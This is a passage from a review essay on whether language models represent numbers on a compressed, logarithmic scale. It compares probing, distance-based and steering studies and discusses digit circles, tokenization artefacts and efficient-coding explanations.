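In the first layer of LLaMA-2-7B, the probes gave roughly the same estimate for numbers of the same length. By layer 10 their estimates followed the true values closely, but they became noisier again in the late layers. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the model first estimates a number's size from its length and then refines the estimate. They also found that the model builds up the value as it processes the digits, since a probe partway through an eight-digit number could recover the value of the digits so far.

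To test whether Mistral uses these directions, the researchers pushed its hidden states along them while it solved four-digit additions. A push of fixed size at layers 14 to 19 increased the answer in 73% of 1,000 problems, far more often than lengthening the existing state did. In one example, the answer to 2,936 + 3,519 rose from 6,455 to 12,515. But any larger answer counted as a success, and when the researchers tried to shift the answer by a chosen amount, the model still gave the original one.

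The same experiment could have tested how the model spaces numbers. A push of fixed size should multiply every answer by the same factor if the scale is logarithmic, or add the same amount to every answer if it is linear. Zhu and colleagues reported only how often the answers grew. In their example, the answer grew by 6,060, nearly doubling, but a single example is consistent with either scale.

### Linear readout and logarithmic spacing

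When a linear probe recovers log₂ n, equal steps along the probe's direction stand for equal ratios, as they would on a logarithmic scale. AlQuabeh and colleagues misread Zhu and colleagues when they cite them for the view that models space numbers evenly, and Cacioli misreads the paper in a similar way. Cacioli tries to reconcile the two sides by arguing that a logarithm is nearly straight over short ranges, so a linear probe can succeed on a logarithmic scale. Logarithms do have this property, but it can't explain probes that worked across nine orders of magnitude, and a linear probe that recovers log₂ n doesn't need that explanation.

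"Linear" describes Zhu and colleagues' readout and "logarithmic" describes AlQuabeh and colleagues' spacing, so both can be true of the same network. This resolves much of the dispute, but Zhu and colleagues did not test whether some other weighted sum would recover n itself equally well.

Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) compared a logarithmic measure with a linear one for pairs of lengths in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*. They asked Qwen3-4B-Base questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. They then used partial least squares on the activations of one of its middle layers to predict either the logarithm of the ratio between the two lengths or their difference in metres. On 1,000 held-out questions, the predictions of the logarithm were much more accurate.

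This result may not be the missing evidence, because the test put the linear target at a disadvantage. The lengths ranged from a thousandth of a millimetre to almost 10,000 kilometres. Over that range, the few questions with the largest distances account for nearly all the variation in the differences, and a regression can do badly on them whatever scale the network uses. A test with lengths between, say, 1 and 100 metres would be fairer.

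### Six models with different spacing

AlQuabeh and colleagues measured spacing more directly. They projected the hidden states onto one axis and computed the scaling-rate index, which is 1 for a logarithmic scale and 10 for a linear one. Their results for six models appear below, with each index converted into a Stevens exponent. "Order" is the rank correlation between the numbers and their positions on the axis.

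| Model | PCA order | PCA index | PCA exponent | PLS order | PLS index | PLS exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.94 | 0.54 | −0.27 | 0.78 | 4.65 | 0.67 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.95 | 0.58 | −0.24 | 0.96 | 1.15 | 0.06 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.97 | 0.83 | −0.08 | 0.93 | 2.62 | 0.42 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.96 | 1.05 | 0.02 | 0.88 | 14.87 | 1.17 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.41 | 1.14 | 0.06 | 0.93 | 2.00 | 0.30 |
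| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.93 | 1.33 | 0.12 | 0.91 | 1.93 | 0.29 |

With PCA, every index is far closer to 1 than to 10. For the five models with good ordering, this supports the claim that the main axis is compressed, but it supports the stronger claim that the axis is logarithmic only for Mistral. In Pythia, each tenfold step is about half as long as the one before. If that pattern continued, all the numbers above 100 would fit into a stretch only 1.2 times as long as the step from 10 to 100, whereas the length of a logarithmic scale has no limit. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, each step is a third longer than the last. These differences are larger than the variation between repeated runs, so it is misleading to say that all language models share one number line.

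The PCA index for LLaMA-3.1-8B means little because PCA barely puts the numbers in order. PLS orders the same model's numbers well at a slightly later layer, so the model does represent their order, but not along the direction in which its early states vary most.

Mistral's index depends heavily on how the axis is chosen. PCA gives almost exactly logarithmic spacing. PLS gives an index of 14.87, which would be more stretched than a linear scale, though with a standard deviation of 8.28 the spacing could also be linear. PLS favours directions along which numbers look evenly spaced, and it apparently found one in Mistral. In GPT-2 Large, PLS gave an index of only 1.15 despite this bias, which is perhaps the best evidence for compression in the whole table.

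AlQuabeh and colleagues also warn that each PCA result comes from a single layer, the one where the main axis accounted for the most variation. Even there, the axis accounted for between 31% and 60%, so much of the difference between states lies off it.

In another experiment, they asked two Llama models for the birth years of celebrities and the populations of cities and countries. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, the hidden states ordered the birth years fairly well (0.84) and gave an index of 0.50, which they interpret as strong compression. But they computed this index from four equally sized groups of answers instead of clusters around powers of 10, so an index of 1 no longer indicates a logarithmic scale. If each group held the same number of people and recent celebrities are more common in the data, the later groups covered fewer years, and an evenly spaced scale would also give an index below 1.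 The ordering was weaker for populations in both models, and the smaller model's hidden states put the birth years in almost no order (0.03).

The only publicly listed version of AlQuabeh and colleagues' preprint is from February 2025, although Sasaki and colleagues cite one from 2026. Two members of the team have since worked on a follow-up by Awad, Elshehaby and colleagues, *Pretraining Numerical Frequency and Number-Line in Language Models*, which measures the PCA spacing of numbers in nine base models. The degree of compression also varies among these models, and it correlates with how common large numbers are in the training text. If that correlation holds up, the differences in compression between models are real and not just measurement error.

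### Cacioli's 96 comparisons

Cacioli avoided choosing an axis by measuring distances between whole hidden states. The stimuli were the 26 numbers, 19 durations from one second to one year, and 14 distances from one metre to 1,000 kilometres, with the durations and distances written in everyday units such as "5 minutes" and "2 hours". Cacioli registered the hypotheses and success criteria before collecting data. The main analysis covered layers 16 to 31 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, giving 96 combinations (2 models × 3 kinds of magnitude × 16 layers).

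The logarithmic scale fit better than the linear one in all 96 cases, with both cosine and Euclidean distance. Its rank correlations with the measured distances ranged from .68 to .96. For numbers in Llama, at the layers where the fit was best, the logarithmic scale accounted for 83% to 88% of the variation in the distances and the linear scale for 14% to 32%. The base version of Llama-3-8B, which has had no training to follow instructions, fit just as well, so the spacing seems to come from learning to predict text.

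The large gap in R² for numbers is stronger evidence for the logarithmic scale than its better fit in all 96 combinations. Each layer makes a limited change to the states it receives, so neighbouring layers give similar distances, and the 96 combinations are closer to six separate results. The linear scale is also easy to beat. Of the 26 numbers, 20 are no larger than 100, so a linear scale puts 190 of the 325 pairs no more than a tenth of the greatest distance apart. Any network that keeps 3 well apart from 80 will fit it poorly. For durations, the linear scale has almost no chance of fitting well, because it places a day only 0.3% of the way from a second to a year.

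The power law is a more serious alternative. For durations, it had a better AIC than the logarithm at 9 of the 16 layers in Llama and at 4 of 16 in Mistral. Cacioli takes this to mean that the models compress time slightly less than a logarithm would.

Cacioli later added Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, testing it only on numbers. A logarithmic scale again fit best at every layer analyzed, but outside the final layer it explained at most 54% of the variation, with a rank correlation of at most .79. Cacioli suggests that this may be because Qwen's hidden states are smaller, with 3,584 dimensions instead of 4,096, but a reduction of one eighth seems too small to explain so large a difference.

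The other half of the variation in Qwen might come from wave-like patterns. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) report that different families of models develop nearly the same waves in their input embeddings, the lists of values that represent tokens before the first layer. In a wave that repeats every 10 numbers, 20 would be closer to 30 than to 25. Cacioli planned to look for such waves in whatever the three scales failed to explain, but only if their R² fell below .20 at most layers. That didn't happen, so Cacioli didn't run the test. Cacioli treats this as a lack of evidence for waves, but a strong logarithmic trend can coexist with a periodic pattern, and Qwen has enough unexplained variation to allow for one.

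### Comparing the fitted exponent with human ones

The fitted Stevens exponent for numbers was about 0.01 in all three of Cacioli's instruction-tuned models. Human exponents come from a different kind of measurement, so the gap between 0.01 and even the 0.33 for brightness does not support Cacioli's conclusion that the models compress more than any human sense does.

Stevens's exponents describe ratings, which also depend on how a person turns a sensation into a number. Distances between hidden states involve no ratings, so the activity of neurons is a closer biological counterpart. Nieder and Miller found that a logarithmic scale described the responses of number-selective neurons in monkeys slightly better than any power law they tested. Compared with those neurons, an exponent near 0 is unremarkable, because a power law with such an exponent is close to logarithmic.

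The exponent also depends on how one measures distance. Suppose a network represented the number n by switching on the first n of 1,000 coordinates, as a thermometer fills up. This code is linear, since every extra unit switches on exactly one more coordinate. But the Euclidean distance between two numbers is the square root of their difference, so 1 and 10 are 3 apart and 100 and 1,000 are 30 apart. That is the tenfold ratio one expects from a power scale with an exponent of 0.5. The cosine distance is

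1 − √(smaller number / larger number),

which depends only on the ratio and puts all the pairs in exactly the same order as a logarithmic scale. One linear code thus gives an exponent of about 0.5 by one measure and a perfect rank correlation with the logarithm by the other. Cacioli's models can't be using this particular code, because the logarithm won with both measures. The example does show that an exponent taken from distances belongs partly to the ruler.

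It is also odd that all three networks gave an exponent of 0.01. Networks trained on different data are unlikely to match exactly, and the fitting routine may have stopped at the smallest value it allowed. If so, the best exponent could be 0 or even negative, as in AlQuabeh and colleagues' results for Pythia and GPT-2. It is safe to conclude that the distances are about as compressed as on a logarithmic scale. A fair comparison with people would require asking the same models to rate the sizes of numbers and fitting the exponent to their ratings.

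### Newer models and ordinary text

AlQuabeh and colleagues and Cacioli measured models with at most about 8 billion parameters, all from 2023 and 2024 except the older GPT-2. Sasaki and colleagues tested newer models with up to 32 billion parameters on comparisons of quantities, but they compared the logarithmic and linear targets only in the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

In *NumerosityVLM*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied models that take both pictures and text. They gave the language part of each model the sentence "The number is n" for every n from 1 to 100 and projected the hidden states at layer 12 onto the main PCA axis. In the four models that were best at counting objects in pictures, a logarithmic curve accounted for about 95% of the variation in position along this axis, and a straight line accounted for about 73%. The language parts of these four are Qwen2, Qwen2.5 and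 Qwen3 models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Over this range, a straight line would account for 80% of the variation even if the scale were perfectly logarithmic, so the 73% is consistent with a nearly logarithmic scale. The results for the models that were worse at counting were poor and mixed.

One of the four language parts is a version of Qwen2.5-7B, the same size and generation as the model that fitted the logarithm worst in Cacioli's study. The two results need not conflict, because Fu and colleagues looked only at the main axis, while Cacioli used distances in all 3,584 dimensions. Qwen may have a logarithmic axis and also represent much other information about each number.

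Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *The Representational Geometry of Number*, placed the numbers 1 to 9 in sentences about quantity, comparison, arithmetic and order. In BERT, an early language model, and in Qwen2.5-Math, the similarity between two numbers' hidden states fell almost perfectly with the distance between the numbers. Evenly spaced numbers would also produce this pattern. The size effect, in which small numbers lie further apart than large ones with the same difference, is more informative. BERT showed it in all these tasks. Qwen2.5-Math showed it in sentences such as "A number bigger than two is three" and "The number after two is three", but not in the matching sentences about smaller numbers and predecessors. The spacing in Qwen2.5-Math evidently depends on how the number is used in the sentence.

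The clearest evidence against a simple number line comes from natural text. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) took numbers from 5,000 samples of web text and labelled each by its order of magnitude, so that 7 belongs to class 0, 70 to class 1 and 700 to class 2. In Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B, linear probes predicted the class of new numbers only moderately well, with an R² between 0.54 and 0.69. Capturing 90% of the variation between the average hidden states of the classes took four or five axes, and the classes did not line up in order. Bassi and Tomar also examined Gemma with sparse autoencoders, networks that split hidden states into simpler features. None of the 20 features that varied most between classes rose or fell steadily with magnitude.

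The main axis in their data accounted for 40% to 62% of the variation, about the same as in AlQuabeh and colleagues' study, but the numbers were no longer in order along it. The most likely reason is that numbers in real text have many uses. A four-digit number may be a year, a price or part of an address, and a network has to distinguish these uses to predict the next word. Averaging over them mixes differences in meaning with differences in size. Yuchi and colleagues found a similar drop in precision within a single model, Mistral-7B. A probe for log₂ n had a median error of 2.3% on artificial sentences, and one trained on numbers from scientific papers had a median error of 19%.

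The compressed number line is easiest to find in sentences such as "The number 47 is a quantity", where the number's size is almost all there is to represent. It is less clear how well it holds up in ordinary use. A direct test would put Cacioli's 26 numbers into passages that use them as prices, dates, scores and page numbers, and compute a separate distance matrix for each use. If a logarithmic scale fit the distances best in every matrix, the network would have a general scale for number. If it fit best only for prices and scores, the scale would apply to quantities, and numerals used as labels would be arranged some other way.

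## Is the apparent scale an artefact of digits, tokens and word frequency?

The number of digits in a whole number is its base-10 logarithm, rounded down, plus one. A network that represented only how many digits a number has would put 1 to 9 at one point, 10 to 99 at another and 100 to 999 at a third, with equal steps between them. The distances between its representations would look logarithmically compressed, even though it represented 100 and 999 identically.

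This objection applies to the 26 numbers in Cacioli's main study. If the distance between two hidden states were the difference in the number of digits, the logarithmic scale would account for 64% of the variation across the 325 pairs and the linear scale for 36%. The logarithmic scale would therefore fit better even in a network that represented only the length of a number. Under any rule based on length alone, the logarithmic scale could account for at most 67% of the variation. It accounted for 83% to 88% at Llama's best layers, so length alone cannot explain Llama's result. In Qwen it accounted for at most 54% outside the final layer, and length could be responsible for all of that.

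Comparing two pairs of numbers can show whether a network represents magnitude or only the number of digits. The numbers 99 and 100 are almost equal but differ in length, while 100 and 999 have the same length but differ almost tenfold. On a logarithmic scale, 100 and 999 are 229 times as far apart as 99 and 100. A network that tracked only length would place 99 and 100 one step apart and put 100 and 999 at the same point.

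### A circle for each digit

Levy and Geva argue that models store a number as its separate digits. Their first evidence is that when Llama 3 8B added seven numbers, most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. If the correct sum was 833, the model was more likely to write 633 or 823 than 831 or 834. Noise on a single number line would instead make the closer answers more likely.

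They then trained a separate probe for each digit position. The probe maps a hidden state to a point on a circle, where the digit t belongs at

(cos(2πt/10), sin(2πt/10)).

Levy and Geva trained probes to read each digit of a number as an angle on a circle, with consecutive digits 36 degrees apart and 9 beside 0. They used 1,800 numbers up to 2,000 for training and 200 others for testing. Averaged over all but the earliest layers, the probes recovered every digit for 91% of the numbers in Llama and 92% in Mistral. Accuracy was no more than about 20% in most other bases, and less than 1% when the probe used a single circle for the whole number.

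Llama receives "375" as one token, so its input doesn't mark the separate digits. It must have learned them from how numbers occur in text. Levy and Geva also found evidence that the probes work on numbers written as words, which they weren't trained on, so the digit code is more than a copy of the written characters.

Researchers tested whether Llama uses this circular digit code by giving it prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and moving the hidden state to the opposite side of one digit's circle, which should turn 375 into 325. The model wrote exactly the intended number in 10% to 15% of cases and came close in about half. A comparable shift along a linear magnitude direction succeeded less than 1% of the time. The digit circles clearly affect the output, but their low success rate makes it unlikely that they are the only thing that does.

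Digit circles alone cannot explain the logarithmic fit, because they contain no number line. The table compares the distances that four accounts predict. The circle distances use 099 for 99 and a radius of 1 for every circle. Edit distance is the smallest number of character insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one numeral into the other.

| Pair | Tenfold steps apart | Difference in length | Edit distance | Distance on digit circles |
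|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 and 100 | 0.004 | 1 | 3 | 1.07 |
| 100 and 999 | 1.00 | 0 | 3 | 1.46 |
| 200 and 201 | 0.002 | 0 | 1 | 0.62 |
| 200 and 300 | 0.18 | 0 | 1 | 0.62 |

On the circles, 200 is the same distance from 201 as from 300. A stronger alternative to the logarithmic scale would combine the circles with length, using length to indicate approximate size and the circles to identify the exact number.

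### Waves that repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers

The circle for the last digit amounts to a pair of waves that repeat every ten numbers. Researchers find such waves by applying a Fourier transform to a network's input embeddings for the numbers 0 to 999. The transform splits a sequence into waves of different periods and measures the strength of each. A spike at period 10 means that part of the embedding rises and falls once every ten numbers.

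*Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every language model examined, from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, and in much simpler word embeddings. The same spikes appear in a plain count of how often each number occurs in the training text. Round numbers are common in writing, so the counts peak at multiples of ten. A spike could therefore reflect only word frequency.

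They proved that a spike is necessary but not sufficient for a linear probe to read the last digit. For example, let the "embedding" of each number from 0 to 99 be the sum of its two digits. The average embedding then rises by one with each last digit from 0 to 9, which produces a spike at period 10. But 4, 13, 22 and 40 all have the same embedding, so no probe could tell which of them ends in 4.

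Fu and colleagues found the same thing in networks of about 300 million parameters trained on identical text. They scored probes for a number's last digit on a scale from 0 (guessing) to 100 (perfect). The probe scored 85 on a transformer, the design behind most language models, and about 0 on an LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time, even though the LSTM had a larger spike. When they replaced every number in the transformer's training text with a random one, keeping the overall frequencies the same, the spikes remained but the probe's score fell to chance. Number frequencies are therefore enough to produce the spikes, but a network must be trained on numbers in meaningful contexts to learn a usable digit code.

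Even the transformer's probes were near chance at predicting a number's remainder after division by 3, 7 or 9. The waves' periods of 2, 5 and 10 all divide ten evenly, so the waves seem to come from decimal notation rather than a general ability to do arithmetic.

The waves can be extremely precise. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, built a probe that compares an embedding with a fixed table of sines and cosines, one row for each number from 0 to 999, and picks the best match. Because every number has a row, the probe can identify numbers missing from its training set. It recovered such numbers almost perfectly in most of the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 models they tested, and failed completely on the controls, which were random vectors and shuffled embeddings. Štefánik and colleagues later used similar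 probes on hidden states from ordinary sentences about subjects such as medicine and cooking. Accuracy was above 80% nearly everywhere except in some first and last layers.

Kadlčík and colleagues take their result to contradict Zhu and colleagues' linear probes for the logarithm, which did much worse. But Kadlčík and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it rounded to the right whole number, and a probe can fail this test while still putting the numbers in nearly perfect order. The result shows that the waves encode the exact value, but a rough logarithmic scale could still exist alongside them.

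The waves are not necessary either. The embeddings of OLMo 2 32B barely show the pattern, and its sinusoidal probe did poorly, yet the model got only 0.05% of simple additions wrong.

### Numbers as strings

Depending on the context, "911" can be a quantity or a string of characters. Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, asked six models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999. They tried to predict the ratings from edit distance and from a numerical distance that they call log-linear. For positive numbers, their formula for it reduces to

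1 − (smaller number / larger number).

It depends only on the ratio, as a logarithmic distance does, but it levels off near 1 for numbers that are far apart.

On average across the models, the log-linear distance between numbers alone explained 61% of the variation in the ratings, edit distance alone explained 21%, and the two together explained 73%. Replacing the log-linear distance with a plain difference reduced the combined figure to 57%. The ratings therefore depend mostly on the ratio between the numbers, but also on their spelling.

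The mixture of numerical distance and edit distance changes with the context. When the numbers appeared in the prompt as str(911), programmers' notation for a string, the share for edit distance alone rose to 31% and the numerical share fell to 41%. Writing int(911), for an integer, lowered the share for edit distance to 16%. Edit distance also mattered more when the notation was unfamiliar. In Llama-3.1-70B, numerical distance accounted for 78% of the variation in base 10 and edit distance for 11%. When the same numbers appeared in base 4, numerical distance accounted for 34% and edit distance for 37%. A model that had converted the numerals to magnitudes would have given the same ratings in both bases.

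Marjieh and colleagues also asked the models to choose a substitute for a chemical at 785 parts per million, with 685 and 791 available. The nearer value is 791, but 685 shares more digits with the target. On such questions Llama-3.1-8B chose the wrong substitute 37% of the time with three-digit numbers and 47% with five-digit ones. GPT-4o did so in 0.02% and 0.4% of cases, even though its similarity ratings depend heavily on shared digits. A model can therefore mix numerical distance with digit similarity in its ratings and still choose correctly.

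Spelling seems to matter more in embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector for use in search. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) reports that these models, including recent large ones, track how similar two numerals are as strings more closely than how far apart they are in value.

### The jumps at 10 and 100

*Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (Cacioli, 2026) tests the length objection most directly. Cacioli measured distances among the numbers 4 to 20, which span the change from one digit to two, and among numbers from 70 to 130, which span the change from two to three. He compared a smooth logarithmic scale with one that added a fixed extra distance to every pair on opposite sides of the boundary. The table gives each scale's highest rank correlation in any layer tested.

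| Model | Around 10: smooth | Around 10: with jump | Around 100: smooth | Around 100: with jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | .92 | .94 | .44 | .68 |
| Llama-3-8B (base) | .93 | .96 | .34 | .62 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | .89 | .93 | .14 | .32 |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | .83 | .89 | .26 | .39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | .79 | .83 | .24 | .40 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | .60 | .70 | .18 | .58 |

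The scale with a jump fit better at every layer tested in all six models. Around 10 the improvement was small, because the smooth scale already fit well in most of them. Around 100 the smooth scale fit badly. The steps between neighbouring numbers also showed a jump at 10. In the six models, the step from 9 to 10 was between 1.4 and 2.3 times the average of the other steps between 4 and 20, compared with 1.05 times on a perfectly logarithmic scale.

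To test whether the jump came from the change in length, Cacioli placed imaginary boundaries at 15 and 150. Adding a jump at 15 made the fit worse in every model, and adding one at 150 raised the average correlation by at most .04. For temperatures, adding a jump at a boundary in meaning, between cold and hot at about 22°C, also made the fit worse. The temperature result is weaker evidence because people disagree about where hot begins, but together with the results at 15 and 150, it strongly suggests that the jump comes from the written form of the number.

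Tokens cannot be the whole cause. Longer numerals take more tokens in Gemma, Qwen, Mistral and Phi, but Llama has a single token for every number up to 999 and still shows the jump between 99 and 100. Llama must have learned from text that these numbers belong to different groups. They differ in use as well as length. For example, two-digit numbers can be ages or the last two digits of a year, and 100 is a round number. Cacioli's data do not separate the effect of length from the effect of use.

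Cacioli reports that the jump at 100 is 4 to 13 times as large as the one at 10, but these ratios compare improvements in correlation, not the sizes of the jumps. The numbers around 10 span a fivefold range, while those around 100 differ by less than a factor of two. Because the numbers around 100 are so close in magnitude, a jump of the same size would affect the order of the distances far more there. The narrow range also helps explain why the smooth scale fits so badly near 100. The correlations of .14 to .44 show that a logarithm poorly predicts the fine spacing there, but they provide little evidence about the spacing from 1 to 1,000.

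### Controls for length, tokens and frequency

In the main study, Cacioli included the logarithm and the number of digits as predictors in the same analysis of the 325 distances. The logarithm explained 55% to 63% of the variance left after accounting for digit count, and digit count explained 8% to 15% of the variance left after accounting for the logarithm. Because these percentages (partial R² values) are fractions of different amounts of variance, they cannot be added. The logarithm still explains much of the variance once length is accounted for, and a network that represented only length could not produce this result.

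The choice of stimuli allows another explanation, however. Of the 26 numbers, 24 are a single digit, alone or followed only by zeros, such as 7, 40 or 300. The exceptions are 15 and 150. A network could therefore fit the logarithm closely by combining a numeral's length with an ordered scale for its first digit. One could reasonably call that combination a rough logarithm rather than an artefact, since scientific notation works the same way, but it would not be a smooth scale.

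The probe that Yuchi and colleagues trained on artificial sentences had a typical error of 2.3%. Length and the first digit alone would leave a typical error of about 5% or more, so the probe must also have used later digits. The number of characters cannot explain its accuracy either, because it worked for both ordinary numerals and scientific notation, and 5.7 × 10² and 5.7 × 10⁸ are equally long. The probe could still have relied on length in one notation and on the exponent in the other, which would explain why probes trained on one notation transferred so poorly to the other, with R² values of 0.56 and 0.34.

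To test whether tokenization explains the apparent scale, Cacioli repeated the analysis with only single-token numbers, and R² changed by 0.006. This control is weaker than it appears, because in Llama it removes only one of the 26 numbers. Better evidence against a tokenization artefact is that Llama and Mistral both have log-compressive distances, even though they split numbers into tokens very differently.

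Small numbers are more common than large ones, so frequency needs a separate check. Cacioli chose 26 nouns whose probabilities in the model closely matched those of the numbers and measured the distances between the nouns in the same way. If frequency alone arranged hidden states along a line, the nouns should have formed a similar gradient, but they did not. Their distances had rank correlations of .41 to .66 with differences in meaning and only .04 to .17 with differences in frequency.

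The results for nouns rule out the scale being merely a by-product of how common each token is. The frequencies of numbers could still lead a network to compress its scale for magnitude during training, but that would explain how the scale arises, and the scale would still exist.

Number words such as "eight" and "forty-seven" would provide a cleaner test of all these objections, because they have no digits and their lengths follow magnitude much less closely than those of numerals. Cacioli planned this test but did not run it.

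### A rough scale and an exact code

The evidence for digit codes is strong, and so is the evidence for a rough compressed scale. Hidden states have room for both, and Levy and Geva themselves allow that other representations of number may exist alongside the circles. If the rough scale and the digit circles lie in perpendicular directions, then

distance² = (distance on the rough scale)² + (distance on the circles)².

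Three circles of radius 1 can contribute at most about 3.5 to the distance between two numbers, however far apart the numbers are, while the contribution of the rough scale keeps growing. The rough scale can therefore dominate the distances between 1 and 1,000. It hardly changes between 70 and 130, so distances in that range depend mostly on the digits and the jump at 100. As a result, the same network can look strongly logarithmic over a wide range and only weakly logarithmic near 100.

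Work on addition supports this kind of mixture. Kadlčík and colleagues cite an earlier finding that hidden states combine a steadily increasing component with periodic ones, like a helix. *The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found both a discrete digit and a continuous value in the same hidden states when Qwen3-4B added three ten-digit numbers. The continuous value is the carry before rounding down, not the size of a whole number. For example, if the columns to the right add up to 1.51 units of the current column, the correct carry is 1. In the model's last layer, the states form ten clusters, one for each digit it might write next, and their positions within a cluster vary with the unrounded carry. As that value approaches 2, the states drift towards the next digit's cluster. The model's errors are concentrated in the gaps between clusters.

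An estimate read from the logarithmic scale is too imprecise for copying or adding numbers, so a model that does either correctly needs the digits. The scale is useful for comparing sizes because it directly represents 578 as closer to 600 than to 60. A later computation can get this from the digit circles only if it takes account of which digit stands for hundreds.

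## Why would training produce a compressed scale?

Training only adjusts a language model to predict the next token better, so a compressed number scale must come from the text, the learning procedure, or both. The usual explanation is efficient coding, which neuroscientists developed to explain compression in animal senses. The theory makes a numerical prediction, and Cacioli has supplied the word counts needed to check it.

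### Sharing out a limited range

A device that has to report numbers between 1 and 1,000 using only ten responses could assign each response an equal range. The first response would then cover roughly 1 to 100, the second 101 to 200, and so on. If small numbers are more common, with frequencies proportional to 1/n, two-thirds of the numbers it receives produce the first response, which therefore gives little information about the number. The device conveys an average of 1.87 bits per number, out of a possible 3.32.

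The device conveys the most information when it uses all ten responses equally often. For this distribution, the boundaries are then about 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 63, 126, 251, 501 and 1,000. Each response covers a doubling, so equal steps stand for equal ratios.

The same reasoning works for a continuous scale. Let the internal value M run from 0 to 1, with the same small amount of noise everywhere. Information is greatest when M falls equally often in every part of its range, and this requires

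dM/dS = p(S),

where p(S) is the probability density of the stimulus S. The scale is steep where stimuli are common and shallow where they are rare. Adding up the slope shows that M(S) is simply the share of all stimuli smaller than S. If p(S) is proportional to 1/S, the sum is a logarithm, for the same reason as in Fechner's derivation. Because the noise is uniform, the just-noticeable difference is inversely proportional to the slope, so it grows in proportion to S, as Weber's law requires.

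In 1981 Simon Laughlin compared this rule with recordings from cells in the blowfly's visual system. He measured how often different contrasts occur in natural scenes and how strongly the cells respond to each. The response curve closely resembled the cumulative distribution of contrasts, and the result became classic evidence for efficient coding. But Park and Pillow (2026), in *Bayesian efficient coding*, found that another rule fits Laughlin's data better. The predictions of a code that minimises the average square root of the error differed from the measured responses by 0.015 (root mean square), compared with 0.051 for the code that maximises information. They chose the best of several error rules after seeing the data, which favours their account somewhat, but the improvement is large.

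The choice of rule matters because maximising information ignores the size of errors. If a rule penalises large errors more heavily, the code has to keep more of its range for rare values. In a fine-grained code that minimises the average of |error|^q, the slope is proportional to p(S)^(1/(1+q)). For a 1/S distribution, both Park and Pillow's square-root rule (q = 0.5) and minimising squared error (q = 2) give power scales rather than logarithmic ones, with exponents of 1/3 and 2/3 respectively.

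Ganguli and Simoncelli (2012), in *Implicit embedding of prior probabilities in optimally efficient neural populations*, found a similar dependence for whole populations of neurons. They fixed the number of neurons and the average number of nerve impulses, and asked how to distribute both across the range of stimuli. Maximising information requires a density of neurons proportional to p(S), which makes the just-noticeable difference proportional to 1/p(S). Minimising the average squared just-noticeable difference requires a density proportional to the square root of p(S), which makes the just-noticeable difference proportional to p(S)^(−1/4). If p(S) is proportional to 1/S, the first rule gives Weber's law, while under the second a thousandfold increase in the stimulus raises the just-noticeable difference less than sixfold. *Neural and perceptual signatures of efficient sensory coding* (2016)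 compared both rules with measurements of neurons and human thresholds, and the information rule matched the data more closely.

Language models are trained on another objective, the probability they assign to the correct next token. This objective rewards representing a number's size only where size helps predict the following text. Weber's law would follow if a network obeyed the information rule, but nothing in the training guarantees that it does.

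### What the word counts predict

Cacioli collected 6,046,515 mentions of the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 in 500,000 documents from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. The fitted power law was

frequency of n ∝ n^(−0.773).

Cacioli considers this close enough to 1/n, arguing that any exponent between 0.5 and 1.5 gives approximately logarithmic compression. Cacioli does not work out the scale that 0.773 implies, but it follows from the derivation above. If the slope is proportional to n^(−a), the scale follows n^(1−a), apart from constants, so the predicted Stevens exponent is 1 − a, or 0.227 here. Each tenfold step is then 10^0.227, or 1.69, times as long as the one before, and the stretch from 100 to 1,000 is 2.8 times as long as the stretch from 1 to 10.

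| Frequency exponent a | Predicted Stevens exponent | 1 to 10 | 10 to 100 | 100 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 7.1% | 22.3% | 70.6% |
| 0.773 (measured) | 0.227 | 18.1% | 30.5% | 51.4% |
| 1 | 0 (logarithmic) | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | 70.6% | 22.3% | 7.1% |

The theory predicts a square-root scale at one end of Cacioli's range and, at the other, a scale on which single digits take up 71% of the space. These scales resemble a logarithm only in the weak sense that compressed scales are hard to tell apart with rank correlations.

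The fitted exponent in Cacioli's models was 0.01, so they compress numbers more than the simple theory predicts. Part of this gap may be an artefact, since exponents fitted to distances depend on how one measures distance. GPT-2 Large provides a separate and fairer check, because OpenWebText imitates the text that OpenAI used to train GPT-2. OpenWebText's word counts predict a scaling-rate index of 1.69. AlQuabeh and colleagues measured 0.58 with principal component analysis and 1.15 with partial least squares, and both values indicate more compression than predicted. The other objectives make the mismatch worse. With the same counts, the square-root rule predicts an exponent of 0.48 and the squared-error rule 0.74.

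Cacioli suggests that the extra compression arises because networks lack the metabolic limits of brains and because numbers have to share the hidden state with everything else the network represents. In efficient coding, however, compression is worthwhile because capacity is limited, so removing limits should lead to less compression. The second reason is more plausible, but supporting it would require measuring how much of the hidden state the network uses for numbers.

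A power law with a single exponent also does not fully describe the distribution of numbers in text. Benford's law is the observation that about 30% of numbers in documents begin with 1, more than with any other digit. Cacioli found that the leading digits in OpenWebText were within one or two percentage points of this law, but an exact power law with an exponent of 0.773 would make 1 the leading digit only about 26% of the time.

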